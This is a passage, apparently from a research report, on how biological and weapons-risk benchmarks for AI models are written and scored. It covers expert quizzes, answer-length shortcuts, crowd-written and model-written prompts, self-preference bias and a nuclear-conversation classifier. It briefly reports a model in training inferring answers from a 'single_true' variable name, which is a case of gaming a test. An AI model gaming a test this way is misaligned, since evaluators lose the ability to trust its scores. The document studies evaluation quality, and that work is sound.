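Experts can also overlook gaps in a question because they already know what a complete answer contains. Zhang and colleagues found such a gap in their own study of novices, which included a long virology task. Three of the ten rubric criteria for one part of the task concerned a step that the instructions for human participants never mentioned. The researchers scored people on the other seven, so novices didn't lose marks for omitting a step they hadn't been asked about.

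### Quiz facts and planted errors

Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests in developers' reports after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It judged the virology test substantially more informative than the alternatives and thought many WMDP items resembled science quiz questions. Factual questions are quick to write and easy to check, so an author who has to produce many items will tend to write them.

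Quiz questions favour models, which have some information about everything, over specialists, who know a lot about one subject. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the expert baseline on WMDP as 60% and the score of OpenAI's o1 as about 87%. But Zephyr-7B, a small and now very dated model, had already scored 63.7% on the biology items. If the 60% baseline applies to those items, Zephyr outscored the experts, though few people would have chosen it over a biologist for laboratory advice.

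WMDP's format does suit one of its purposes, which is testing unlearning methods. Those tests need questions on many separate facts to show which ones a model has lost, and the questions don't need to resemble problems an attacker would face. The format becomes a problem when a developer uses the same percentage as evidence about weapons risk.

The research organisation FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA to test AI research assistants. The test's planted errors are artificial in a different way. Epoch AI doubts that they resemble the errors people really make, and also points out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The man in the bread example could likewise have reread the recipe and noticed that it never called for water at 70 °C.

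An author who plants an error knows the right answer. When a real experiment fails, the scientist may never find out why, and without a known cause, a question based on the failure would have no reliable answer key.

One might expect obvious, artificial errors to flatter a model. OpenAI's results point the other way. Its short-answer version of ProtocolQA uses errors that OpenAI itself calls "egregious", and its TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in unpublished procedures:

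| Question set | Expert baseline (80th percentile) | Experts tested | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 19 | 41.36% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 12 | 48.44% |

The experts did much better on the obvious errors, and Astra did slightly worse. The panels were small and had different members, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Astra may also have proposed sensible fixes that weren't in ProtocolQA's answer keys. Still, the more artificial set gave the lower estimate of risk.

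Lack of practice doesn't seem to fully explain low scores on this kind of question. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained another model, gpt-oss, to find them. Even after this training, gpt-oss was worse than the experts at debugging procedures.

### Clues in the wording

Like the multiple-choice version of the bread question, WMDP has many shortcuts, and the simplest is to choose the longest answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that doing this every time scores 46% on the biology questions, against 25% for guessing. Question writers probably produce this pattern without noticing, because they qualify the right answer to make sure it is true and have no reason to take the same care with the wrong ones.

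O'Brien and colleagues then gave three models the four options without the question. The models still chose the right answer between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 biology items. The researchers classed those as shortcut items and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. They also ran several small open models on both groups:

| Model | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
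| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| The same design, trained on filtered text | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Leaving out the shortcut items lowers the scores by about 7 to 10 points, which could change a decision. With a pass mark of 60%, for example, OLMo-2 and Gemma would pass on the full set and fail on the robust one. But the experts who set the baseline could see the same clues, so an evaluator would need to rescore the experts on the 868 remaining items before drawing any conclusion.

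The drop also overstates the effect of wording alone. If only one of four options about bread is true as a general statement, a baker could use her knowledge of baking to pick it without seeing the question. The last two rows of the table suggest that this happened with WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues trained one of their two models on text from which they had removed most material related to biological threats. Its accuracy was 17 points lower than the other model's on the shortcut items and only 9 points lower on the robust ones. If the shortcut items had depended purely on wording, removing that material should have made little difference to them. The filtered model still got 57% of the shortcut items right, more than twice the rate of guessing, so wording probably helped as well.

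O'Brien and colleagues took a stricter approach, having each model rate the likelihood of every answer without seeing the others. On the 1,076 items for which this made sense, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell to 46.28%. Some of this fall comes from losing clues from the other options, but some may come from the method, because a model can have learned a fact and still assign a low likelihood to an awkwardly phrased statement of it.

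WMDP's review process was unlikely to catch these clues. Its experts were checking whether the answers were correct and whether they were sensitive, and a reviewer who knows the answer has no need to notice that it is the longest. The clues are a reason to test, before publishing a set, whether a model can pick the correct answers from the options alone, which takes almost no effort. They aren't a good argument against expert authors, since anyone who writes multiple-choice questions can make the same mistake.

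Clues can also lie outside a question's wording. OpenAI is retiring a test in which a model had to find which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model in training inferred that only one did, because the name of a variable in the test software contained "single_true".

### OpenAI's troubleshooting and long-form questions

OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to avoid several of these faults. It asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write down procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. Anyone who started from a published procedure had to change several steps significantly, so that a model couldn't rely on having read the original. The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. After other experts reviewed the questions, 156 remained, covering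 52 procedures. Answers are short and free-form, so a model has no options to compare.

Having experts write the questions deals well with shortcuts and quiz facts, and partly with artificial errors. The author still invents the mistake, but somebody who has done the work might plausibly make it. This approach does not address the gap between expert and beginner, because the authors and the people in the human baseline all have PhDs.

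Writing three questions about each procedure also makes the set less informative than 156 unrelated questions would be. A model that understands a procedure will tend to do well on all three questions about it. If the correlation between answers about the same procedure is *ρ*, the 156 questions carry as much information as 156/(1 + 2*ρ*) unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 98 questions, and the standard error on Astra's score rises from 4 points to 5. Asking 156 scientists for one procedure each would avoid this, but that many would be hard to find.

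OpenAI thinks the set may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, although Astra scored only 48.44%. Refusals explain part of this discrepancy, since the score rises to 63.46% if they count as correct. OpenAI presumably also doubts that the remaining questions can separate stronger models from weaker ones.

The long-form questions that Gryphon Scientific wrote for OpenAI come closest to the hazard itself because they test whether a model can plan and develop an attack. The model has to write a full answer, which a grader scores with a rubric. It has no answer options to draw clues from, and recalling a memorised fact helps little. But the score then depends on the rubric and on how consistently graders apply it.

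Refusals are an even bigger problem here than with SecureBio's pathogen questions. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the version it planned to release scored 0.0 on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, the copy passed the expert baseline on the same questions.

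## Questions written by non-specialists, crowds and hired suppliers

Experts can easily forget what a beginner doesn't know, so some projects ask non-experts to write part of the test. The main argument for this, made by Ackerman and colleagues, is that people with little skill are more likely than capable groups to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still cause a lot of harm. They would also ask different questions. A government weapons programme might want details of the latest techniques, whereas a small extremist cell would mostly ask about basics.

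A question's wording matters as well as its subject. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical threat model in which novices might get PhD-level advice "in an accessible manner", but the accompanying test consists of laboratory troubleshooting questions, which a beginner may not know how to ask.

A novice's vague question will often get a vague answer, so questions written by novices may make a model look less capable than it is. The result is realistic for someone who asks once and gives up, but less so for someone who spends months on a project, learns the vocabulary and asks again.

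The other argument for using non-experts is that a larger group is likely to cover more of the important questions. Suppose each author has a one-in-five chance of thinking of a particular important question. Three authors working independently have a 49% chance of including it, five have 67% and fifteen have 96%. Graduate students are numerous enough to hire fifteen for every topic, while experts are too scarce. These percentages are too high if the authors all studied the same thing, since they will tend to miss the same questions.

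### Experts and students in the Biothreat Benchmark Generation project

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project, published in December 2025, used both kinds of author. The consultancies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group produced it, and their ten experts had already divided a bacterial attack into 117 tasks. The Frontier Model Forum supported the project through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

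Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while trying to complete a task. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on each task. Five people, including at least two experts, worked on each of the tasks where the experts expected AI to help most. The writers aimed for roughly 5 to 15 queries per task. Each query had to be realistic, necessary for the task and not tied to one species of bacterium. They produced 2,991 queries, about 200 per person.

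Ackerman and colleagues used "non-expert" narrowly, to mean competent graduate students, or people of similar ability, with little or no technical background in biology. The three whose backgrounds they list were a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism, a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism, and someone at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. One of the experts was a professor of terrorism studies. These non-experts probably asked more basic biology questions than a microbiologist would have, but they knew far more about attacks than most people. The researchers chose them partly for that knowledge, because they couldn't recruit real attackers and assumed that people who study terrorists' methods could imitate how terrorists think.

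The researchers then cut the 2,991 queries to 1,361. Their reasons are easier to see with questions about baking:

| Problem with the query | Equivalent question about baking | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to answer without AI | "How hot should the oven be for bread?" | Removed it |
| Impossible to understand | "How much rise for the when?" | Removed it |
| Same meaning as another query | "Why is my loaf flat?" and "Why didn't my bread rise?" | Kept one or merged them |
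| Not specific to the subject | "How do I rent a shop?" | Set it aside for other safety tests |
| Already a detailed instruction to a model | "Now redo that plan for someone with only a toaster oven." | Set it aside for the next stage |

Most of these cuts are sensible, but together they may have undone some of the benefit of using non-experts. Non-experts presumably write more of the queries that a search engine can answer or that nobody can understand. Suppose that each group wrote half the queries, and that 60% of the experts' queries survived but only 31% of the non-experts'. The overall survival rate would be close to the actual rate, and experts would have written about two-thirds of the final list. Ackerman and colleagues don't say how many of each group's queries survived, so nobody outside the project can tell whether this happened.

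They also reworded several queries to make them clearer or technically accurate. This makes the answers easier to judge, but it can remove the mistakes that make a beginner's question useful. If a novice baker asks how long to boil the yeast, a helpful model will tell him not to boil it. Once an editor has fixed the question, it no longer tests whether the model would correct the mistake.

Leaving out general questions about terrorism, such as how to communicate covertly, creates a different problem. Ackerman and colleagues themselves criticise older question sets for neglecting the operational side of an attack. An attacker would need answers to the general questions too, even though they have nothing to do with biology. A model could therefore score low on the biological set and still give an attacker substantial help with other tasks, and the developer would miss this unless it also ran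 a more general security test.

### From queries to prompts

A query describes what the attacker wants to know, and a prompt is the exact text someone types into the model. One query can produce many prompts. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidates from people writing prompts through a website, from red-teaming and from existing question sets.

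The website contributors had to turn queries into prompts, and the researchers planned to reward them for prompts that were good at revealing dangerous help. For the red-teaming, they planned a simulation in which people of varying skill would play attackers in a series of scenarios. This could produce questions that nobody would think of while working through a list, because a player who has just failed at one step has a reason to ask about it. The third source, prompts from older question sets, is less independent of earlier work because the prompts carry over their authors' habits and any blind spots.

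After removing duplicates, the researchers tested whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift, and rejected any that people could easily answer with traditional search tools (those not based on language models). They then checked for general quality and kept 1,010 prompts, or at most about one in seven.

A prompt could pass if its answer was not on the web, if the question was too complex for simple searches, if finding the answer would take a long time (possibly several hours), or if the search returned inaccurate information.

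These reasons imply different amounts of uplift. If the answer isn't on the web, a model that supplies it may give the attacker something they couldn't otherwise get. If the answer takes an afternoon to find, the model saves an afternoon, which would hardly matter to someone planning for a year. The last reason depends heavily on who searched, because a skilled searcher might have found a better page. Uplift is therefore possible on a prompt that passes the test, but whether the model provides any depends on its answer.

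### What the trial run found

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the prompts on an open model they chose not to name. The prompts have no answer key, so 15 experts in biology, biosecurity or covert operations rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, danger and other qualities.

The set contains no answers, so the researchers were willing to name real dangerous bacteria in it instead of harmless stand-ins. They point out that a model's training data may include much less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled species than with a common one, but much more about the controlled species' history as a weapon. A question about a stand-in could therefore overstate or understate how well the model answers questions about the dangerous species.

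The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 6 out of 10, grouped by why the prompt had passed the uplift test:

| Why the prompt passed | Accurate | Complete | Accurate, complete and potentially dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer possibly not on the web | 90.2% | 34.3% | 10.5% |
| Too complex for simple searches | 90.1% | 42.5% | 9.9% |
| Findable, but slow to find | 88.4% | 42.9% | 11.6% |
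| Search gave an inaccurate answer | 86.9% | 44.2% | 9.4% |

The model's answers to the first group were less complete than its other answers, but the experts rated them as accurate slightly more often. This is surprising because the model learned largely from text on the web, so one would expect it to find this group the hardest. The model may have worked out answers that nobody had published. Or the answers may have been online and the searchers missed them, or the experts may have been generous when they had nothing to check an answer against. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

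The choice of what to count affected the result much more than the reason for inclusion. On the researchers' scale from A to F, the model got an F for accuracy, with 87.7% of its answers meeting the threshold, and an A on the combined measure, with 10%. A developer could therefore have seen alarming risk or fairly little, depending on which of the two it used. The 10% is a cautious figure, because it includes answers with a danger rating as low as 6, which means only that an answer raises some uncertain security concerns. At a stricter threshold of 8, the combined share was 1%.

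One of the other summary measures is unreliable. The paper reports that 47.6% of answers overall were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, but it reports between 75.9% and 94.4% for every stage of an attack. The overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every stage.

Ackerman and colleagues divide the results by stage of attack and reason for inclusion, not by who wrote the prompt. Their case for having non-experts contribute therefore rests mainly on argument. The results don't show whether non-experts' prompts gave a higher, lower or equal estimate of risk compared with experts' prompts. To find out, developers and outside researchers would need the prompts and a record of who wrote each one.

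### Three suppliers for AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit industry group known for its tests of computing speed, hired three companies to write a much larger set of prompts for AILuminate, a general safety test for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories, ranging from violent crime to defamation. One category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. Its 2,000 prompts are split evenly between practice and official grading.

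Unlike the question sets in the earlier sections, AILuminate measures whether a chatbot gives hazardous responses, not whether it has expert knowledge. Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to ruin a rival bakery's dough. The first knows how but refuses, so it would pass a test like AILuminate. The second agrees to help but suggests a method that wouldn't work. It might well fail for encouraging sabotage, although only the first could have given useful help. A good AILuminate grade is therefore evidence about a chatbot's safeguards and doesn't show that the model would be harmless without them.

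MLCommons chose the suppliers fairly carefully. It started with more than 25 candidates and invited six to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored each of these candidates on its organisation, proposal, past work, method and cost, while a seventh managed the process without scoring. Second interviews helped decide the final three.

Each supplier wrote roughly a third of the prompts, spread evenly across the categories and two imaginary users. One user asks for hazardous material directly, and the other knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading reason for asking. Neither is an expert attacker who keeps adapting to the model's replies, so tests with these prompts probably understate what such an attacker could get.

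This even split is a good way to measure how much the choice of supplier matters. If one supplier's prompts drew hazardous responses more often than another's, it couldn't be because that supplier had written more about weapons. Each supplier contributed about 333 of the 1,000 official weapons prompts. If a chatbot gave hazardous responses to 5% of these prompts, the standard error of the rate for one supplier would be about 1.2 percentage points, and MLCommons could expect to detect a gap between two suppliers of about 3.5 points.

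To compare the prompts themselves, Ghosh and colleagues plotted them by supplier on a map that places prompts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm grouped the prompts into 13 clusters, and GPT-4 labelled them. The labels mostly follow the hazard categories, with two clusters each for violent crime and intellectual property. A map like this can show that one supplier neglected part of a topic, but it would take separate scores for each supplier to tell whether a chatbot would have earned a different grade if another supplier had written all the prompts.

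MLCommons also asked 15 volunteers to check between 30 and 50 prompts each for realism, and concluded that all the suppliers were generally satisfactory. The volunteers made at most 750 checks, spread across English, French, Hindi and Chinese prompts. Even if every check had been on a different English prompt, they would have covered only about 3% of the set. This is enough to catch a supplier whose work is mostly bad, but it could easily miss a problem confined to one category.

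### Sensational requests

An obvious way for a supplier to satisfy a brief for prompts about weapons is to make the requests sound as evil as possible. The reviewer can then see at once that a prompt belongs in the category, but the chatbot detects this just as easily and refuses.

A real saboteur would probably not mention a plan to destroy a rival's reputation. He might just ask what stops dough from rising, which is harder for a chatbot to refuse because honest bakers ask it too. Ackerman and colleagues make the same point about low-skilled attackers, whose questions may be identical to those of harmless beginners. But innocent-looking prompts are harder to grade. Under AILuminate's guidance, graders should assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous, and chatbots may give general information that is common knowledge. A supplier can thus make a chatbot look safer by writing prompts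 that are either too blatant or too subtle.

Sensational prompts lower the measured risk in a capability test if refusals count as failures. Tone matters less if the evaluator uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Vagueness then matters more, because a request for something "really deadly" doesn't specify a problem to solve. Starting from a list of tasks, as the biothreat project did, is a reasonable way to reduce vagueness, and realism checks help with tone.

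### Payment and duplicates

Paying writers for each question encourages them to write quickly. Suppose a writer earns $20 per question and can write either four careless questions or one good one in an hour. Careless work then pays $80 an hour, while careful work pays $20.

The usual remedy is to pay only for questions that reviewers accept, but this works only if the reviewers are strict. If they accept 90% of careful questions and 30% of careless ones, a careful writer earns $18 an hour and a careless writer earns $24. The careless writer stops earning more only when reviewers reject more than about 78% of his questions. Reviewers also have to read four times as many questions from him for each hour of writing.

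SecureBio told contributors that it paid per question and that they could write as few as one. It also offered $200 for recommending another specialist, but only if that person submitted at least five questions good enough to keep. This condition gives the recommender a reason to think about quality before SecureBio reviews anything. It suits a small profession where people know one another's work, and would be less useful with an anonymous crowd. The organisers of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for the best entries, which is another way to reward careful work.

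If contributors earn more for prompts that pass a particular test, such as being unanswerable with a search engine, they can pass it by adding complications. "How do I make rye bread?" is easy to look up, but adding "at 2,000 metres in a gas oven that cuts out every nine minutes" makes the question hard to look up and irrelevant to most bakers. Prompts like this would pass the biothreat project's uplift test for complexity without representing anything an attacker is likely to want. A reviewer who understands the task has to reject them, so experts are still necessary even when they don't write the questions.

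Writing prompts in large numbers also produces near-duplicates. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of an original if the variants weren't essentially the same and the supplier explained the template. Suppose a supplier's 333 weapons prompts consisted of ten variants on each of about 33 originals, and a chatbot's results on variants of the same original had a correlation of 0.3. The prompts would carry as much information as about 90 unrelated ones, and the standard error in the earlier example would rise from 1.2 points to 2.3.

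If experts and non-experts work separately, counting the duplicates before removing them gives a rough idea of how many questions both groups have missed. For example, if experts think of 40 different questions, non-experts think of 30, and 12 are on both lists, the standard estimate is that about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 questions exist, of which the two groups have found 58. The estimate is too low if the same questions are obvious to both groups, which is likely, but even an underestimate would show that the list is incomplete.

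### Copying the examples

Writers who are unsure what a client wants will imitate the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) compared the examples researchers gave crowdworkers with the questions the crowdworkers wrote for several language tests, and found the same patterns in both. The paper suggests that giving writers only a few examples may limit their imagination.

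Expert guidance is a particular problem for a project that hires non-experts for their fresh perspective. The biothreat project gave its writers extensive instructions and examples, and for some tasks it added prompts for thought taken from the experts' notes on sub-tasks. This probably made the queries more relevant and consistent, but some of the non-experts' queries may be experts' ideas in simpler words. If so, the two groups' agreement about what an attacker would ask is weaker evidence than it looks.

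More varied examples would help. A project could also give different examples to different writers, or give some writers none until they had finished a first batch. If the questions changed a lot with the examples, this would show that the project's instructions were shaping the questions. This would cost almost nothing, though the writers without examples would produce more unusable questions.

### Writers who use a chatbot without saying so

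People who are paid to write can now have a language model do it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a study cited in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), reports in its subtitle that crowdworkers "widely use large language models for text production tasks". There doesn't appear to be a recent published estimate of how many people who write safety tests do this. The rate could be higher than among those crowdworkers, since models have improved and the work is tedious, or lower, since many models refuse to write about weapons.

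Researchers are still working out how to respond to crowdworkers who use models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers on what made them suspect model use, how reliable their detection tools were and what they did with the suspicious answers. It also asks respondents whether they used AI to fill in the survey.

Hiring beginners is pointless if they secretly use a language model to write their questions, because the model turns a confused question into a clear one. Hidden use also makes the author's influence harder to measure. Suppose the tested model scores 60% on questions that people wrote and 80% on questions that a language model wrote. If a language model secretly wrote 30% of the supposedly human questions, the tested model would score 66% on that set, and the apparent gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. An evaluator might then underestimate how much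 authorship matters.

MLCommons required its suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each prompt. Suppliers have less reason to lie about using a model under this rule than under a ban. But a supplier may not know whether its writers used one, and if the client pays more for human work, both suppliers and writers have a reason to hide model use.

Monitoring writers' computers is stricter, but a writer can still read a chatbot's answer off a phone. Quizzing non-experts about their questions is also hard, because they were chosen for not understanding the subject.

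For a small project, it may be most reliable to have the writers work in a room without their phones. At five minutes a query, the biothreat project's 15 writers would have needed about 17 hours each, which is tolerable. AILuminate's 24,000 prompts would have taken 2,000 hours in total, so a client buying that many will probably have to rely on disclosure and spot checks.

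## Questions written by language models

Many people who build safety tests openly use language models to write questions. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 review by participants in a research training programme, estimates that 45% of the AI safety tests in one public database contain model-written questions.

### From seed to finished question

Someone first chooses a seed, such as a textbook chapter, a regulation, a list of topics or a few expert examples. A language model, called the generator, turns the seed into questions. Software, which often includes other models, discards faulty questions, and people then check some or all of the rest.

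*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 hazardous requests in six fields, including chemistry, biology and pharmacology. Experts picked terms from official hazard standards and drug-control documents. The team looked up alternative names for the terms and put them into request templates, some from an older safety test and some written by hand. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the requests to make them more varied. Three small models answered each request, and a fourth model judged whether the answers were harmful. The researchers dropped requests that never drew a harmful answer, and people inspected the final set.

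Like AILuminate, SoSBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, so it needs no answer key. GPT-4.1 gave answers that broke usage policies 50.3% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 84.9% and GPT-5 20.4%. All three models are now old.

Jiang and colleagues had the generator rewrite material that people had chosen, but other projects rely more on models. For *SciHazard* (2026), several leading models with access to reference databases wrote 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 that test for needless refusals. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), whose topics include weapons, models wrote every prompt and response.

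At the other extreme, the generator only fills gaps in a template. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand video, had Gemini 2.5 Flash complete fixed questions, while the right and wrong options came from existing annotations of the videos. The three methods would look like this in baking:

| Method | What the model does | Source of the answer key | Human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
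| Full generation | Writes a question about bread and its answer | The model | Choosing topics, checking questions and answers |
| Rewriting | Turns a baker's question about a flat loaf into one about pizza | The baker, if the answer still holds | Writing the originals, checking the new versions |
| Template filling | Completes "What happens if you double the ___?" | A baker's table of results | Making the table and the templates |

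### The first model-written tests

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early large example. The part that the 2024 review examined has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. Most categories concern a model's attitudes, for example toward gaining power, and none concerns knowledge of weapons. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest one at a time from examples. In a second request, a model picked the option that showed the behaviour being tested, and crowdworkers spot-checked the results.

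The reviewers found that models answered human-written and model-written questions differently. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

That 63-point gap may not be real. The reviewers also found that the entire answer key was inverted for some categories, including power-seeking. If the model-written half had this error and nobody corrected it before the comparison, Haiku's true rate on that half was 12% and the gap was only 13 points.

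When the reviewers generated new questions with a newer model, the average gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they told the model to cover the same topics as the human authors. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from differences in topic.

They also found more mundane faults, such as options with notes indicating which was correct, items with no question, and questions that appeared more than ten times. But the human-written questions weren't clearly better. An automated grader gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10 for quality, against 8.1 for the model-written ones. The grader came from a different company than the generator, which reduces the risk of favouritism, though it may still have given higher scores to the general style of model writing.

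Researchers still use material from the 2022 project. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, includes its statements about seeking power.

### What generation costs

Generating questions with language models is cheap. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write questions from five books and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them. The 1,854 finished tasks cost $514.76, or about 28 cents each. WMDP's expert-written questions cost about 200 times as much each. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of questions about company finances, cost 31 cents per accepted question, even though nearly nine in ten source passages produced nothing usable.

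These figures leave out most of the human labour. If a biologist on $85 an hour spent ten minutes checking each question, this would add about $14 per question, roughly 50 times the cost of generating it. A carefully checked set might still cost only a quarter as much as WMDP. Rewriting and template filling also need human work at the start, but 100 templates with 50 possible entries each give 5,000 questions.

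Experts can't write this many prompts. For *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, 15 specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. SoSBench has more than five times as many prompts.

The extra volume may add little, though. Jiang and colleagues also scored models on a random tenth of SoSBench, and the results correlated at 0.997 with those from the full set. The other 2,700 prompts were therefore not needed just to rank the models. A larger set helps more when an evaluator needs separate scores for many narrow topics.

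### Why evaluators use it anyway

The best argument for using models to write questions is probably that they can keep producing new ones. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and expert-written questions are too expensive to replace often. At 28 cents a question, a developer could generate a new set for every model it releases. The set might not be completely new, because a generator can repeat published questions from its own training data. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) gave its generators a structured summary of each subject instead of the original questions, which makes direct copying less likely.

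Language models can also cover many combinations of topic and user. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) combined rules from a written policy on chemical hazards with imaginary users and situations. With 40 rules, 25 users and 10 situations, this method would give 10,000 prompts, more than most people would write by hand.

Another aim of that project was to avoid relying on sensitive material written by people. When a model writes the questions, fewer experts have to put dangerous ideas on paper, but somebody still has to read the output to review the set properly. Generation can also create new sensitive text. SciHazard's models, for instance, first identified the main technical obstacles to misusing each regulated substance. A developer would need to protect the generator's working notes as well as the finished questions.

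### Writing prompts about classified subjects

Sometimes the people who know which questions to ask aren't allowed to share them with the company that needs them. Anthropic had this problem when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Together they built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported the project.

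Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year and then gave the company a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Because the NNSA had to keep other information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. The NNSA checked whether the scores from Anthropic's classifier matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

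This arrangement let government experts use what they knew without writing it down, because they could object to a label and keep the reason secret. But they could check only the prompts they were given. If the shared list left out a warning sign because the sign was classified, the generator was unlikely to include it in a prompt.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a false alarm rate as high as 3.7% could flag none of them by chance. Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations.

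The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic started using it. It flagged conversations about nuclear weapons in news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, to recognise them as harmless. Anthropic says that the classifier still worked well, but that real conversations were more complex than its generated examples. The test may also have been too easy because, according to Axios, the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it.

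### Models that do well on their own questions

A generated test can favour the model that wrote it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written test. On average, models' ratios were 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests than on the human-written one, and 0.058 higher on their own language tests. If the group's average score were 60%, these differences would be about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language.

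Wrong answer keys accounted for most of the advantage, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language. Topic choice and writing style accounted for the rest.

Wrong answer keys can favor the model that wrote them. Suppose a model writes 100 questions, gets 12 of the keys wrong, and then takes the test alongside an equally good rival. Both answer 70 of the 88 correctly keyed questions correctly. On the other 12, the author repeats nine of its own mistakes and gets credit for them, while the rival happens to give the keyed wrong answer on two. The author scores 79 and the rival 72.

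*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models had an advantage on tests they wrote, even when they supplied no answer key. Three models each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. When independent software scored the translations, each model ranked slightly higher on its own texts than on the others', by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place, and every model came first on its own test.

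The effect can be larger for an individual model. *RankJudge* (2026) tests how well 21 models judge conversations. When it replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, Opus rose from eleventh to third, and the other models' ranks hardly changed.

Other studies found that models had little or no advantage on questions written by a model from their own family. For *DevBench* (2026), a programming test, three models from different companies each wrote 684 candidate questions, and models from the writer's family had no advantage beyond what chance would explain. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), in which models look for anomalies in text, reports almost no family advantage for any of the four models that wrote questions. Across the 16,669 questions that Zheng and colleagues generated, family effects were mostly modest.

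These results may be compatible. If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, there should be little of it in programming, where running the code can show whether an answer works. Biology questions rarely have such a simple check. No published study appears to measure self-preference on questions about weapons, but a bias of a few points would matter for a model near its pass mark.

Combining tests written by several models reduces bias. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the average bias was 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. Generating more questions didn't help, since the bias stayed at 0.021 when the number per subtopic rose from 50 to 200. But combining models can't remove mistakes that all of them learned from the same sources.

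### Answers the generator doesn't know

A model can write a confident, well-worded answer key that is wrong. For example, the key might attribute a dense loaf to strong flour when the baker had actually cut the rise short. The explanation sounds like something a baker would say, so a reviewer who doesn't bake would probably accept it.

Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the generated answer keys, and it marked 87.7% of them correct. Giving the generators one another's answers before they settled on a key raised this only to 89.2%. These were mathematics questions, which models are good at, so keys for laboratory problems with no published solutions would probably contain more errors.

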